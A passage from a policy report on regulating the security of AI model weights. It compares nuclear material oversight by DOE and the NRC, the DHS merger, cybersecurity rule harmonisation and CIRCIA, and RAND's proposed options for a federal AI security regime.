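This also removes an easy way for holders to reduce the hazard. A chemical site could keep less stock or switch to a safer substance, and many water facilities did switch, according to a DHS paper that GAO cites. A developer can't make a model safer by storing only part of it, but requiring a separate security plan for each location would encourage the developer to keep fewer copies.

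## Weapons-grade nuclear material under two US agencies

The sites that store and process weapons-grade nuclear material all have a federal security regulator. They have no exemption like the one Congress gave waterworks under CFATS, which could leave a waterworks with weaker security duties than a chemical plant. However, some nuclear sites answer to the Department of Energy and others to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and in 2007 auditors found that the two agencies were preparing their sites for different attackers.

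### The 1974 split

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, and in 1954 gave this one agency the jobs of both encouraging commercial nuclear power and regulating its safety. According to the NRC's *Our History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the new industry. Critics in the 1960s said its rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant sites and the environment were too lax. By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies.

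In October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the AEC, and its two successors opened the following January. The NRC took over regulating civilian nuclear power and materials. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) got the weapons programme, the promotion of nuclear power and other energy work. ERDA became part of the new Energy Department in 1977, according to Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025), a history of the split by the two agencies' historians.

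The split ended the conflict of interest for commercial nuclear power but not for weapons work. According to the NRC's *Governing Legislation*, the NRC does not regulate defence nuclear facilities, so the Energy Department oversees security at sites it owns. Private companies also process weapons-grade material, mostly under contract to the department. The NRC regulates those companies, even though their material is much the same as the department's.

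In a commentary on AI policy, de La Bruyère (2025) praises centralised federal oversight of nuclear technology, which began with the AEC, for letting the industry grow safely. The AEC is a good precedent for federal control but a poor one for giving a single agency every job, because Congress abolished it for combining them.

### The attacker a site must defeat

Each agency sets its security standard in a classified document called a design basis threat, which describes the likely size and abilities of the attacking force that a site must be able to defeat. Sites then choose fences, alarms and armed guards to stop that force, and test them in exercises against mock terrorists. Like RAND's security levels for model weights, the standard starts with the attacker rather than a list of measures.

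In 1976, NRC rules required companies to take certain security measures but did not specify whom those measures had to stop. NRC and ERDA's *Joint ERDA-NRC Task Force on Safeguards* (1977) describes a review that year in which inspectors assessed 15 commercial facilities against two assumed threats: one employee in any position, and three well-armed outsiders who might have inside help. The companies generally complied with the rules, yet every facility needed improvements. After the first improvements, eight facilities could withstand both threats, four were still vulnerable to the outsiders, one to the employee, and two to both.

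The inspectors assessed three government sites against the same threats to see whether they were equally protected. All three could easily stop outsiders acting alone, but none could reliably stop a covert group with inside help, and one could not reliably stop a single employee from diverting material. Three sites are a small sample, but using the same threats made the comparison fair.

The task force wanted facilities to prepare for more serious threats, either a conspiracy among several employees or a determined violent assault. It had no evidence that anyone was planning such a theft, but considered this a prudent level of protection. Several companies, mostly the larger ones, replied that fighting off an assault was the government's job, and some considered giving up the work. The task force accepted that private security had limits, and thought almost any site in the country would be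 vulnerable to a group of well over six people with weapons much heavier than automatic rifles.

### GAO's 2007 comparison

Both agencies adopted tougher design basis threats after the attacks of 11 September 2001. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007), the public summary of a classified report, compared how they protected "Category I" material, which terrorists could use to build a nuclear bomb. The agencies had tried to keep their standards comparable, and the NRC had tightened its requirements in 2000 for that reason, but GAO found that the standards now differed.

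The summary does not name the sites, but the NRC had only two licensees with Category I material. An opinion piece by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group, The Hill's *U.S. Nuclear Sites Lack Security, GAO Confirms*, identifies them as Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, and BWXT in Lynchburg, Virginia. Both made fuel for Navy reactors, and together they could store 50 metric tons of highly enriched uranium. POGO claimed that they were preparing for about half as many attackers as the Energy Department's sites, with far less lethal weapons. The real figures are classified, so outsiders can't check this. GAO could disclose some other differences:

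| | Energy Department sites | NRC licensees |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Government | Private companies |
| Latest design basis threat | 2005 | 2003 |
| Heavier weapons, such as fully automatic guns | Guards could have them | Guards lacked the same legal authority |
| Deadly force to protect the material | Guards had legal authority | Guards lacked the same authority |
| Testing of defences | Better-developed computer models and mock attacks | Starting to use computer models and a new programme of mock attacks |

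GAO attributed the different threats partly to how the agencies used a 2003 intelligence assessment of likely attacks on nuclear weapon facilities and similar sites. The Defense Intelligence Agency had mainly developed the assessment, with help from the NRC. The Energy Department relied on it heavily, but the NRC believed it did not apply to commercial sites. The NRC also limited its design basis threat to what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defeat, and left anything larger to federal, state and local government. GAO added that the agencies had stopped fully sharing classified information about how the material could be misused.

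GAO recommended a common design basis threat for all Category I sites. It also wanted the agencies to cooperate on testing, and licensees' guards to have the same powers as the department's guards. Both agencies agreed to cooperate on testing but rejected the common threat. The NRC told GAO that protection could vary with the type, form and quantity of the material at each site. GAO answered in its report that every one of these sites held significant quantities of Category I material. In a letter to Congress the following month, the NRC (2007) repeated its argument and added that some material was more attractive to terrorists. It also noted that the intelligence assessment contained a warning against using it as the sole basis for changing security programmes.

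The NRC's argument about the material is reasonable, because some forms are much easier to turn into a bomb than others. But it justifies stricter rules for the more dangerous forms under either agency. The argument about private guards is weaker, since terrorists would not send a smaller force just because a company owned the site. GAO had already warned in 2006 that the size and type of attack the NRC required power plants to prepare for appeared to reflect what the industry thought it could defend against, and the NRC used a similar process for the two fuel plants.

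### Changes since 2007

The gap in guards' powers narrowed first. By October 2007, state governments had given guards at both fuel plants more authority. GAO reported that the NRC expected to issue a federal rule on heavier weapons within two years, but the NRC did not issue it until 2023.

The Energy Department replaced its design basis threat in 2008 with a policy of "graded" protection. Critics feared that this would weaken security at sites with highly enriched uranium, according to Lobsenz in the trade publication *Defense Daily*. POGO's director, Danielle Brian, asked why sites "need different requirements if they are guarding the same thing". Sources told *The Energy Daily*, another trade publication, that the policy drew on better intelligence about threats to particular sites, which could justify some differences. The department returned to a design basis threat in 2016.

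The agencies also disagreed about research reactors. In 2008 GAO urged the NRC to reassess the consequences of an attack on the reactors it licensed, using a fuller range of expert opinion, and the NRC disputed parts of the report. DOE and the NRC do not appear to have adopted a common design basis threat for Category I material since then. The documents are classified, so the public can't tell how much their versions differ now.

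### Restricted Data

The rules for nuclear weapons information are more uniform than those for the material. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which now covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. Under the U.S. Code, officials can remove data from the category if publishing it would not pose an "undue risk" to national security.

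Most government secrets become classified when an official decides to classify them. Restricted Data is "born secret", so the law treats it as classified from the moment someone creates it. *AI “Born Secret”?* (Zhang and Henderson) explains that this applies even to a student who works out a weapon design from public sources. Sharing Restricted Data is a crime if the person sharing it intends to harm the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to block a disclosure before it happens.

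In 1979, the US government tried to use the Atomic Energy Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on interviews and public information, but the government argued that he had combined ideas in a way nobody had published before. A judge temporarily blocked the article. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the act's secrecy rule was constitutional. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the act as a precedent for restricting AI research, but says it is still unsettled whether the act can constitutionally be applied to privately created data.

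### Whether model weights could be Restricted Data

The rules for Restricted Data, unlike those for classified contracts, apply even to work not done for the government, so they could in principle cover a developer's commercial copy of a model and the copies held by its cloud host and a university.

Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's weights might be born secret if they contain nuclear weapons information that users can retrieve. They think this is more likely for open-weight models. If a developer can stop a closed model from revealing the information, perhaps only its dangerous answers would count as Restricted Data.

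That distinction makes sense for ordinary users but works badly for theft. A thief can run a stolen copy without the developer's filter, and so could retrieve the same secret from it as from an open model. If the filter keeps the weights out of the category, the law would not protect the weights a thief most wants.

LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* describes a broader approach, based on the possibility that an advanced model could work out Restricted Data from public information without being trained on nuclear secrets. The Energy Department could declare that models failing certain safety criteria were likely to produce such data, and require a permit for them. But the existing permits in the eCFR cover Restricted Data "applicable to civil uses of atomic energy", so they are a poor fit for a model that might design a bomb.

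LawAI considers this use of the act somewhat unlikely without new legislation. A court might treat a permit requirement as an unconstitutional restraint on speech before publication. This objection may be weaker for weights than for other software, because people can't read weights as they can source code. The government might also struggle to show that a developer had "reason to believe" its model would be used to harm the country.

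Zhang and Henderson think that last obstacle is less serious than it seems. In the *Progressive* case, once the government had shown that the article could cause harm, the judge seemed to assume that the publisher had reason to believe it would. Developers' public warnings about nuclear risks might then count against them, which would give them a reason to warn less. But the decision does not bind other courts, and a magazine article explaining a bomb is a much clearer case than a general-purpose model that might explain one.

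Even if the legal argument succeeded, it would apply only to nuclear information. A model that could help make a pathogen or attack a power grid would fall outside the category if it contained no secret information about nuclear weapons. Officials would also have to tell developers how to test for information that most developers are not allowed to see. Zhang and Henderson note that informal conversations with the government may work for a few large companies, but that smaller ones need a clear process.

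### Setting a common attacker for weights

The Energy Department and the NRC both recognised Category I material but required sites to stop different attackers. A shared legal category for hazardous AI models would not by itself give them equal protection either. If one agency required holders of the most dangerous models to stop foreign intelligence services and another required them to stop only criminal gangs, a foreign service could steal an equally dangerous model from the less protected holder.

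An AI regulator would be tempted to assume a weaker attacker for the same reason as the NRC, since few companies can keep out a leading state. But leaving stronger attackers to the government is riskier with model weights than with uranium. Police or soldiers might reach a nuclear plant while the attackers are still inside, whereas the holder of the weights may not notice that an intruder has copied them until long afterwards.

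If a company can't meet the common standard, the government could help pay for better security or stop the company from keeping the weights. Nuclear regulation offers precedents for similar measures. In 1976 ERDA expected to be able to reimburse several contractors for security upgrades, and by 2007 the Energy Department was moving its material to fewer, better-protected sites.

The description of the attacker would need frequent updates. The Energy Department took almost two years after September 2001 to write a new design basis threat, according to an earlier GAO report, and hacking methods can change much faster. Some of the description might have to stay secret, but the people guarding the weights would need to see it. The 1976 task force recommended giving every licensee access to the classified information it needed to protect its site, including companies without government contracts.

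## Merging agencies or aligning their rules: homeland security and cybersecurity

Congress could have resolved the difference between the two nuclear agencies by putting all weapons-grade material under one of them or by making both prepare for the same attacker. The federal government has tried both approaches elsewhere on a much larger scale. In 2002 Congress merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). In cybersecurity, dozens of regulators still write rules for private companies, and officials have spent years trying to make those rules agree, a process they call harmonisation.

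### When a second regulator helps

Congress sometimes gives two agencies the same job on purpose. Jacob Gersen, a law professor, explained why in *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006). Agencies that compete have a reason to build expertise, and Congress can use one agency's findings to check the other's. Gersen also discussed the problem of gaps between agencies.

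Anne Joseph O'Connell considered the same choice for intelligence agencies in *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* (2006). Separate agencies can back each other up and challenge each other's conclusions. Unifying them makes it easier to coordinate their work and to tell who is responsible when something goes wrong. She did not think either design was always better.

Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi's *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) argued that coordination is often a better remedy than a merger. Congress can require agencies to consult each other, agencies can sign agreements or write joint rules, and the White House can supervise them. Each agency then keeps its expertise. But courts rarely enforce agreements between agencies, so compliance depends largely on officials remembering them. The officials who inspected their own department's pathogen laboratories in 2015,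 for example, had overlooked such an agreement.

As a safety measure, overlap works only if the regulators make different mistakes. Suppose each of two regulators misses a share *p* of the serious weaknesses at the companies it inspects, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. The chance that both miss the same weakness is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If two regulators each miss 10% of weaknesses and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of weaknesses are missed by both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes, that share rises to 5.5%. With a correlation of 1, it is 10%, because the second regulator catches nothing the first missed.

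A second regulator can make oversight worse. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that people may do less when they believe somebody else is also on guard. Suppose each regulator relies on the other so much that its own miss rate doubles from 10% to 20%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 12% of weaknesses get past both, compared with 10% for one careful regulator working alone.

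A second regulator is most useful when it has its own sources of information, uses a different method and is accountable for its own failures. For example, one regulator might study a company's security plan while the other hires experts to try to break in. Two agencies that check the same documents against the same list will tend to overlook the same flaws. If the law also makes them jointly responsible, each can assume that the other has done the more difficult checks.

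### Twenty-two agencies in one department

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush at first opposed a new department and ran homeland security from a White House office. His budget director warned that answering to Congress would mean fighting terrorism "by a committee of 535 people". In June 2002 Bush proposed a larger merger than anyone in Congress had. His administration argued that more than 100 federal organisations shared responsibility for homeland security, but it was not the main job of any of them.

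Congress passed the Homeland Security Act that November, and most of the agencies moved into the new department in March 2003, with about 170,000 employees. They included the Coast Guard, the customs and immigration services and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The FBI and CIA stayed out, although their failure to share information before the attacks was one of the main reasons for the reform.

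GAO put the merger that created the Department of Homeland Security on its list of high-risk government activities in January 2003, before most of the agencies had moved. It warned that large reorganisations typically take five to seven years. In 2007 it judged that the department had generally met 78 of 171 expectations and had done better in areas such as maritime security than in hiring and computer systems. The department did not get a clean audit of all its financial statements until 2013. GAO narrowed its concerns that year to the department's management, but in 2025 it still listed computer systems and financial management as high-risk.

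These assessments show that the transition took much longer than seven years, at least for the department's administration. They provide less evidence about whether the merger made the country safer. The United States has not had another attack on the scale of 2001, but it also changed its intelligence work, airline security and foreign policy in those years, so nobody can tell how much the merger contributed.

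The merger put the agencies under one secretary, but Congress did not consolidate its oversight of them. The commission that investigated the 2001 attacks found that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees.

### Work that was not about security

Many of the merged agencies had jobs besides security. The Coast Guard, for example, also rescues sailors, inspects ships and responds to oil spills. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, argue that Bush supported such a large merger partly to weaken this non-security work. The agencies got new security duties without enough new money, so they had to take resources from their older duties. The paper also argues that the merger hurt homeland security, because it made the department too big and unwieldy for its main purpose.

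A bipartisan group of legislators tried to keep the Coast Guard out of the Department of Homeland Security to protect its environmental and safety work, as Cuéllar recounts in *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security*. They lost, but the act that created the department required it to keep the Coast Guard's non-security missions intact.

GAO reported in 2004 that Coast Guard ships, boats and aircraft were spending fewer hours on most non-security work than before the 2001 attacks, but that results in those programmes had generally held steady or improved. Harm to the public was therefore harder to find than the shift in resources, at least in the first years. Some of the shift would probably have happened without a merger, since the Coast Guard had to guard ports after the attacks whichever department it belonged to.

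A security department does not always neglect its other missions. In *‘Securing’ the Nation*, Cuéllar (2009) describes the Federal Security Agency, which ran from 1939 to 1953. President Franklin Roosevelt put welfare and public health programmes in it, and officials used the broad meaning of "security" to win support for them. A merger's effect may depend more on what the president wants from the merger than on the security label.

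### The defence of the merger

The merger's clearest practical benefit was probably at the border. Before the merger, travellers dealt with separate customs, immigration and agricultural inspectors, whose agencies had different managers and databases. The department combined them in one border agency, so one officer could do the initial check for all three.

Critics of the reorganisation used FEMA as their main example after its poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The sociologist Charles Perrow titled his 2006 critique *The Disaster after 9/11*. Congress responded to Katrina by giving FEMA more independence and returning some of the work it had lost, but kept it in the department. In 2009 the department's inspector general advised leaving it there, partly because moving it again would cause more disruption.

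Others thought the merger had not gone far enough. In a 2013 thesis, Fronczak argued that the department struggled because it lacked important legal powers and because other agencies still had work that belonged to it. This plausibly explains some of the department's failures, but it is hard to test because a merger's supporters can always blame poor results on whatever it left out. The inspector general's argument is stronger, but it only justifies keeping a merger that has already happened, because a government that has not yet merged its agencies can still avoid the transition costs.

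### Counting the cyber regulators

In cybersecurity, where agencies were not merged, reporting rules were spread across many of them. In September 2023, DHS told Congress that 22 federal agencies (not the same 22 that had formed the department) had 45 cyber incident reporting requirements in force, with 7 more expected, according to IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex federal report finds* (2023). Robert Silvers, the DHS official who led the work, told Bloomberg that the rules had become "too much of a patchwork", according to Insurance Journal's *US Federal Agencies Aim to Streamline ‘Hodgepodge’ of Cyber Reporting Rules* (2023). DHS had consulted 33 departments and agencies, according to *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023), and proposed common definitions and a standard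 72-hour deadline.

GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (July 2026) found 117 cybersecurity regulations for private companies, issued by 37 agencies. Of these, 48 required incident reports, 52 required security plans or other technical information, and 25 required reviews or audits, with some requiring more than one. In finance alone, 15 regulations from eight agencies could require a company to report an incident.

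The counts of 45 and 48 incident rules don't show how much the rules grew, because DHS and GAO counted differently. GAO found the regulations it counted partly through keyword searches and warned that it may have missed some. It also called the requirements only "potentially" duplicative. Two regulators, such as one for banks and one for railways, can both require incident reports without any company having to report to both.

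### Four agencies and one catalogue

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020) measured differences between the rules of four federal agencies that share sensitive data with state governments: the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the FBI, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Social Security Administration (SSA). All four had based their security requirements partly on the NIST catalogue that RAND used for its SL3 controls.

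The catalogue leaves some values for each agency to fill in, such as how many failed logins lock an account. GAO selected 616 of the catalogue's 1,682 controls and enhancements because they had such blanks, and compared what the agencies had written. It counted a requirement as conflicting if its value differed from at least one other agency's.

| | CMS | FBI | IRS | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting requirements | 139 of 281 (49%) | 72 of 118 (61%) | 131 of 220 (60%) | 48 of 61 (79%) |
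| How long to keep audit records | 10 years | 1 year | 7 years | 3 years, preferably 7 |
| How often to assess security controls | Every year | Every 3 years | Every year | No set frequency |
| How often to review access policies | Every year | No such rule | Every 3 years | No such rule |

The percentages make the problem look somewhat worse than it was. The controls GAO had selected were the ones most likely to differ, and states could comply with all four agencies despite many of the "conflicts". For example, a state that kept its audit records for ten years would satisfy all four, though it would pay for more storage than three of them required. Some differences were justified because the agencies protect different kinds of data under different laws.

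The states still had reason to complain. According to StateScoop, 34 of 50 state security chiefs saw moderate to very great variation between the agencies' requirements. None of the four agencies had a policy for coordinating its assessments with the others, so a state might have to give the same documents to several sets of assessors. These assessments cost the federal government about $45 million over three years.

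Some agencies brought their rules closer together without merging. GAO found that the SSA's 2022 revision removed most of the differences GAO had identified, and that the FBI's 2023 revision removed many. The IRS now checks whether it can use another agency's assessment instead of doing a full one of its own. But in early 2024 CMS was still revising its rules, and the White House budget office, which was supposed to coordinate the four agencies, had not carried out either of GAO's recommendations to make them work together.

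The same problem could easily arise with model weights. If two regulators adopted RAND's SL3 controls but set their own rules for how often to test them or how long to keep access logs, a developer could face conflicting requirements under a seemingly common standard. Those differences would matter less than a disagreement about which attackers to stop, but agreeing on the details from the start would take less work than aligning them years later.

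### The unfinished incident rule

Congress tried to improve incident reporting with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The act requires CISA to write a rule covering all 16 sectors the government considers critical. Companies would have to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

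CISA missed the rule's legal deadline of October 2025 and then its own targets of May and September 2026. It sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

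It is uncertain whether CIRCIA will reduce the number of reports. *GAO Confirms Cyber Reporting Burdens as CIRCIA Rules Loom* notes that Congress did not repeal or cut back any existing rule. The act therefore initially adds another. A company could skip the report to CISA if it had sent a similar one to an agency that had an information-sharing agreement with CISA, so any reduction depends on how many agreements CISA signs. The reduction could be large for the 72,000 defence contractors that would be covered and, as Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) points out, already report incidents to the Defense Department.

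Businesses complained that the 2024 proposal did little to harmonise the rules. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has since said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the final version into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Companies can't check how well it fits until the White House releases the text.

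Wider harmonisation has also been slow. CyberScoop reports that the administration paused some of the work after a March 2025 executive order called for a study of an earlier policy, and that the study was still unfinished more than a year later. The March 2026 national cyber strategy made harmonisation a priority again. In September 2025 and June 2026, GAO asked the National Cyber Director's office about its plans but had received no answers by the end of June 2026.

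CIRCIA could still matter a great deal for model weights because, under the proposed rule, a substantial loss of confidentiality can make an incident reportable even if nobody is hurt. A large AI developer or cloud company would probably count as part of the information technology sector, so it might have to report a theft of weights within three days of discovering it. The California, New York and Illinois laws generally require a report only after a theft has injured someone. But CIRCIA would mostly exempt small businesses, which could include some contractors that store weights, and it sets no standard for protecting the weights.

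### The costs of merging and of dividing

Both arrangements have costs, and some of the costs of one are the benefits of the other.

| | One agency | Several agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Money and time | A long transition | Duplicate reports and audits every year |
| Expertise | Specialists can lose influence or leave | Each regulator has to find its own |
| Failure | One mistake or funding lapse can stop everything | Some holders may have no regulator |
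| Capture | Companies have only one agency to win over | Companies may seek out the most lenient agency |
| Missions | One job can crowd out another | Weight security may be nobody's main job |

DHS shows how difficult it is to move large, established agencies, but a single regulator for model weights would probably be easier to set up. Few federal officials now oversee weight security, so there would be much less to merge. Dividing oversight, by contrast, creates extra work every year. Industry representatives told GAO that the time they spent on overlapping cyber rules left less for responding to incidents and improving their defences. For weights, though, only a limited number of organisations would have to do this extra work.

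Merging agencies can weaken their expertise. The homeland security merger moved agricultural inspectors from the Agriculture Department to the new border agency, whose priority was stopping terrorists. GAO found in 2006 that many experienced inspectors said they were doing fewer inspections. In 2005, the government tested 43 detector-dog teams, and 60% failed. Security specialists moved into a general AI agency could lose influence in the same way if the agency gave priority to bias or consumer protection. But separate regulators would have to compete for the few people who know how to stop a foreign intelligence service.

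**A merged department can become a single point of failure.** In early 2026, a lapse in DHS funding forced CISA to postpone public meetings on the CIRCIA rule from March and April until June, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). The budget dispute had delayed a rule for hospitals, banks and power companies. Chemical security had a worse version of this problem when CFATS lapsed in 2023.

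A regulator is captured when it serves the interests of the people it regulates, or of a few politicians, instead of the public. A single agency is an easier target for lobbyists, but evidence from FEMA suggests that a merger can reduce one kind of political influence while leaving another in place. *The Political Economy of FEMA* finds that after FEMA was merged into the Department of Homeland Security, states with members on its oversight committees no longer received more disaster money, but states that mattered politically to the president still got more disaster declarations. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, attributes the change in disaster money to the additional layers of oversight above FEMA. This evidence is modest because the study covers only the few years between the merger and Hurricane Katrina.

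Missions can conflict within a single agency. The Coast Guard's experience suggests that a new priority can take resources from older work. The Atomic Energy Commission had a more direct conflict because it was supposed to promote the industry it regulated. Separate agencies avoid some of these conflicts, but they can neglect a task that none of them considers its own, as EPA and DHS did with security at waterworks.

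Aligning regulators' rules avoids most of the cost of merging the agencies, but it can weaken one of the main reasons for having several, which is that one may catch what another missed. If they all use the same standard, accept the same auditor's report and rely on the same documents, they are more likely to make the same mistakes. They could reduce this problem by agreeing on which attackers a holder of model weights must stop and sharing one incident form, while testing the defences separately and by different methods.

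## Proposals for one AI security regime

Congress could give weight security to one agency without repeating the homeland security merger. Mitch and colleagues at RAND have drawn up a detailed plan for this, along with three weaker alternatives. Several bills in Congress would also put one agency in the lead, but they differ on which one, and most include little about protecting weights.

### What RAND learned from other industries

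Mitch and colleagues compared American security rules for chemical plants, nuclear power, the electric grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services and defence contractors. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Relatively few interviewees worked at AI companies, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

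The comparison could not establish which kind of regime produces the best security, because organisations publish little about how well their defences work. It says more about what makes companies comply, and a company can comply fully with a weak rule. With that limit, the report finds that a regime needs four elements:

- a lead body with enough legal authority, staff and expertise
- clear security requirements
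- checks on whether companies meet them
- penalties or other consequences for companies that don't

Regimes worked less well when one of these was missing. The electric industry had voluntary standards for years, but some companies ignored them until Congress made them enforceable in 2005. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, and a 2019 audit found that some did not require multifactor authentication.

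Some regulators had too few staff even where the law was strong. The federal office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and data breaches rose. At one point it had only 60 investigators for more than a million organisations, or roughly 17,000 each. The office that authorises cloud services for federal agencies also fell behind, and some agencies used unauthorised services instead of waiting. A regulator for model weights would inspect far fewer companies, but its inspectors would need much rarer skills.

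### A mandatory regime in the Commerce Department

RAND's strictest option, SAFE-AI, would need a new law. Congress would turn the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which now tests models by agreement with developers, into an AI Safety and Security Institute that could write and enforce rules. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee major decisions and set the compute thresholds.

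Developers of general-purpose models would register them and report how much compute they had used. The institute would then place each developer in a tier.

| Tier | Training operations | Security duty | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | More than 10²⁶ | Baseline controls, plus defences against state attackers | Regular audits, government break-in tests, continuous reporting |
| Medium risk | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | A plan to meet the baseline controls | Yearly audit |
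| Low risk | Less than 10²³ | Baseline controls | The developer certifies itself |

The baseline could roughly match SL3, and the extra defences could roughly match SL3 and SL4. One suggested rule would require developers to prevent sophisticated nation-state attackers from reaching, copying or altering their weights, but would let developers choose how. This would be a large improvement on the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which let developers decide which attackers to defend against. A developer that met SL4 could still lose its weights to a top-priority nation-state operation.

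Inspectors would visit sites, interview staff and compare each company's security plan with its actual practice. NSA or CISA specialists would also carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in. They already offer such tests free to defence contractors. Developers would have to report serious breaches within 72 hours of discovering them, whether or not anyone had been hurt. The law would protect employees who reported violations.

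A developer that failed an inspection would first get a deadline, such as 30 days for a critical weakness or 90 days for a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, the institute could fine it:

- $100,000 to $500,000 for moderate violations, such as late incident reports
- $500,000 to $10 million for repeatedly failing to put core controls in place
- at least $10 million for critical violations such as wilful negligence, plus perhaps $5 million a day until the developer fixed the problem

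The institute could also stop a developer from training or releasing models, and publish the names of companies that broke the rules.

RAND suggests capping total fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2%. A company with $20 billion in revenue would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days of the daily fine. But a start-up that had raised billions and had no revenue would have a cap of zero. Basing the cap on spending would avoid this.

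The tiers have problems too. The lowest tier has no minimum, so a student who trained a small language model might have to meet something close to SL3. It also relies on self-certification, which RAND's own examples suggest is unreliable. And the duties apply to developers, so a cloud host or university with a copy of the weights would be covered only indirectly, through the developer's plan for its suppliers. To give equally dangerous weights the same protection, Congress would have to extend the duties to every holder, as it did for dangerous pathogens.

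Small companies would object to the cost. Many firms with fewer than 50 employees already say that security rules keep them out of defence work, according to Mitch and colleagues. Unlike those firms, a small AI developer couldn't avoid a mandatory rule by turning down a contract. But exempting small developers would leave their model weights easier to steal, so subsidies would be better. The government already gives small defence contractors free advice and training, and it could also help small developers rent space in a facility that meets the standard.

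### Three weaker options

RAND's second option would make security a condition of selling AI to the government. An accredited assessor would examine the developer's own systems, including those it uses for training, which existing procurement rules can leave out. The required security level would depend on the government data the model handled. A model that analysed personnel records might need only SL1 to SL3, while one that handled secret intelligence would need SL5. A model that could help someone make a pathogen might therefore get weak protection if an agency used it for routine work.

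Under the third option, an industry consortium would write the standards, accredit auditors and publish a list of certified models. Joining would be voluntary, but members that broke the rules would lose their certificates. This option carries the clearest risk of capture, because developers would help write their own rules. The electric industry did something similar, and a federal review found that its cybersecurity standards left out some recommended practices. But developers understand their own systems better than most officials do, so their standards might be cheaper and more practical.

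Under the last option, the government would share intelligence with developers and give them access to its penetration testers and staff vetting. Developers would decide what to do with this help, and there would be no common standard to enforce.

| Option | Developers covered | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | All above the legal threshold | High | High | High |
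| Authorisation for federal use | Those that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Those that join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Those that cooperate | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the judgments of Mitch and colleagues, and they are not entirely consistent. They rate the burden of industry certification as light in the report's summary but moderate in its detailed comparison. Their high ratings for mandatory standards also depend on the regulator having enough staff. Health privacy rules are mandatory and cover nearly the whole sector, yet officials found widespread violations once they began auditing organisations that nobody had complained about.

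The report says the choice between options should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers think advanced AI is, and it does not recommend one option for everyone. It says strict government standards may be justified if a failure could be catastrophic.

### Mixing goals with detailed rules

A regulator can tell companies exactly what to do, or set a goal and let them decide how to reach it. Detailed rules are easier to follow and inspect. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the rules for classified work were easier to comply with because they were unambiguous. Others thought such rules were too rigid, and a security expert warned that companies might do only what the rules list and assume they are safe.

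Rules that set goals suit companies with different systems, but they give weak companies more room to underinvest and require inspectors who can judge a plan on its merits. Small health care providers also struggled to write the risk assessments that flexible rules required.

RAND therefore favours a mixture, which fits weight security well. A regulator can specify the basic measures that experts agree on, such as encryption and access limits. A list of required measures against a leading state might be wrong or soon out of date, so the law could instead name the attacker and make each holder prove that its defences work. The payment card industry offers a useful compromise by letting a company replace a listed measure if it can show that the alternative meets the same goal.

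A mixture would also reduce the damage from slow rulemaking. CISA missed the legal deadline for its incident reporting rule and let its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants go out of date. If Congress specified in the statute the attacker that holders must defend against and left the controls to guidance, holders would have a standard to meet even when the guidance was late. Mitch and colleagues expected the detailed controls to come from NIST standards that did not yet exist. RAND's 2026 list of SL3 controls could fill some of that gap in the meantime.

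### Approval before training

All four RAND options let a developer train a model without first asking permission. Under approval regulation, a company can't sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator agrees that it is safe. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, applies this approach to frontier AI. It has four main steps:

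1. **Authorisation.** Before training a model above a large compute threshold, the developer gives the regulator its plans and expected results. The regulator verifies its safety and security measures.
2. **Training.** The regulator monitors progress and lists what the model must satisfy before release, while the developer plans a test for each requirement.
3. **Testing.** The developer runs the tests, and the regulator checks the results.
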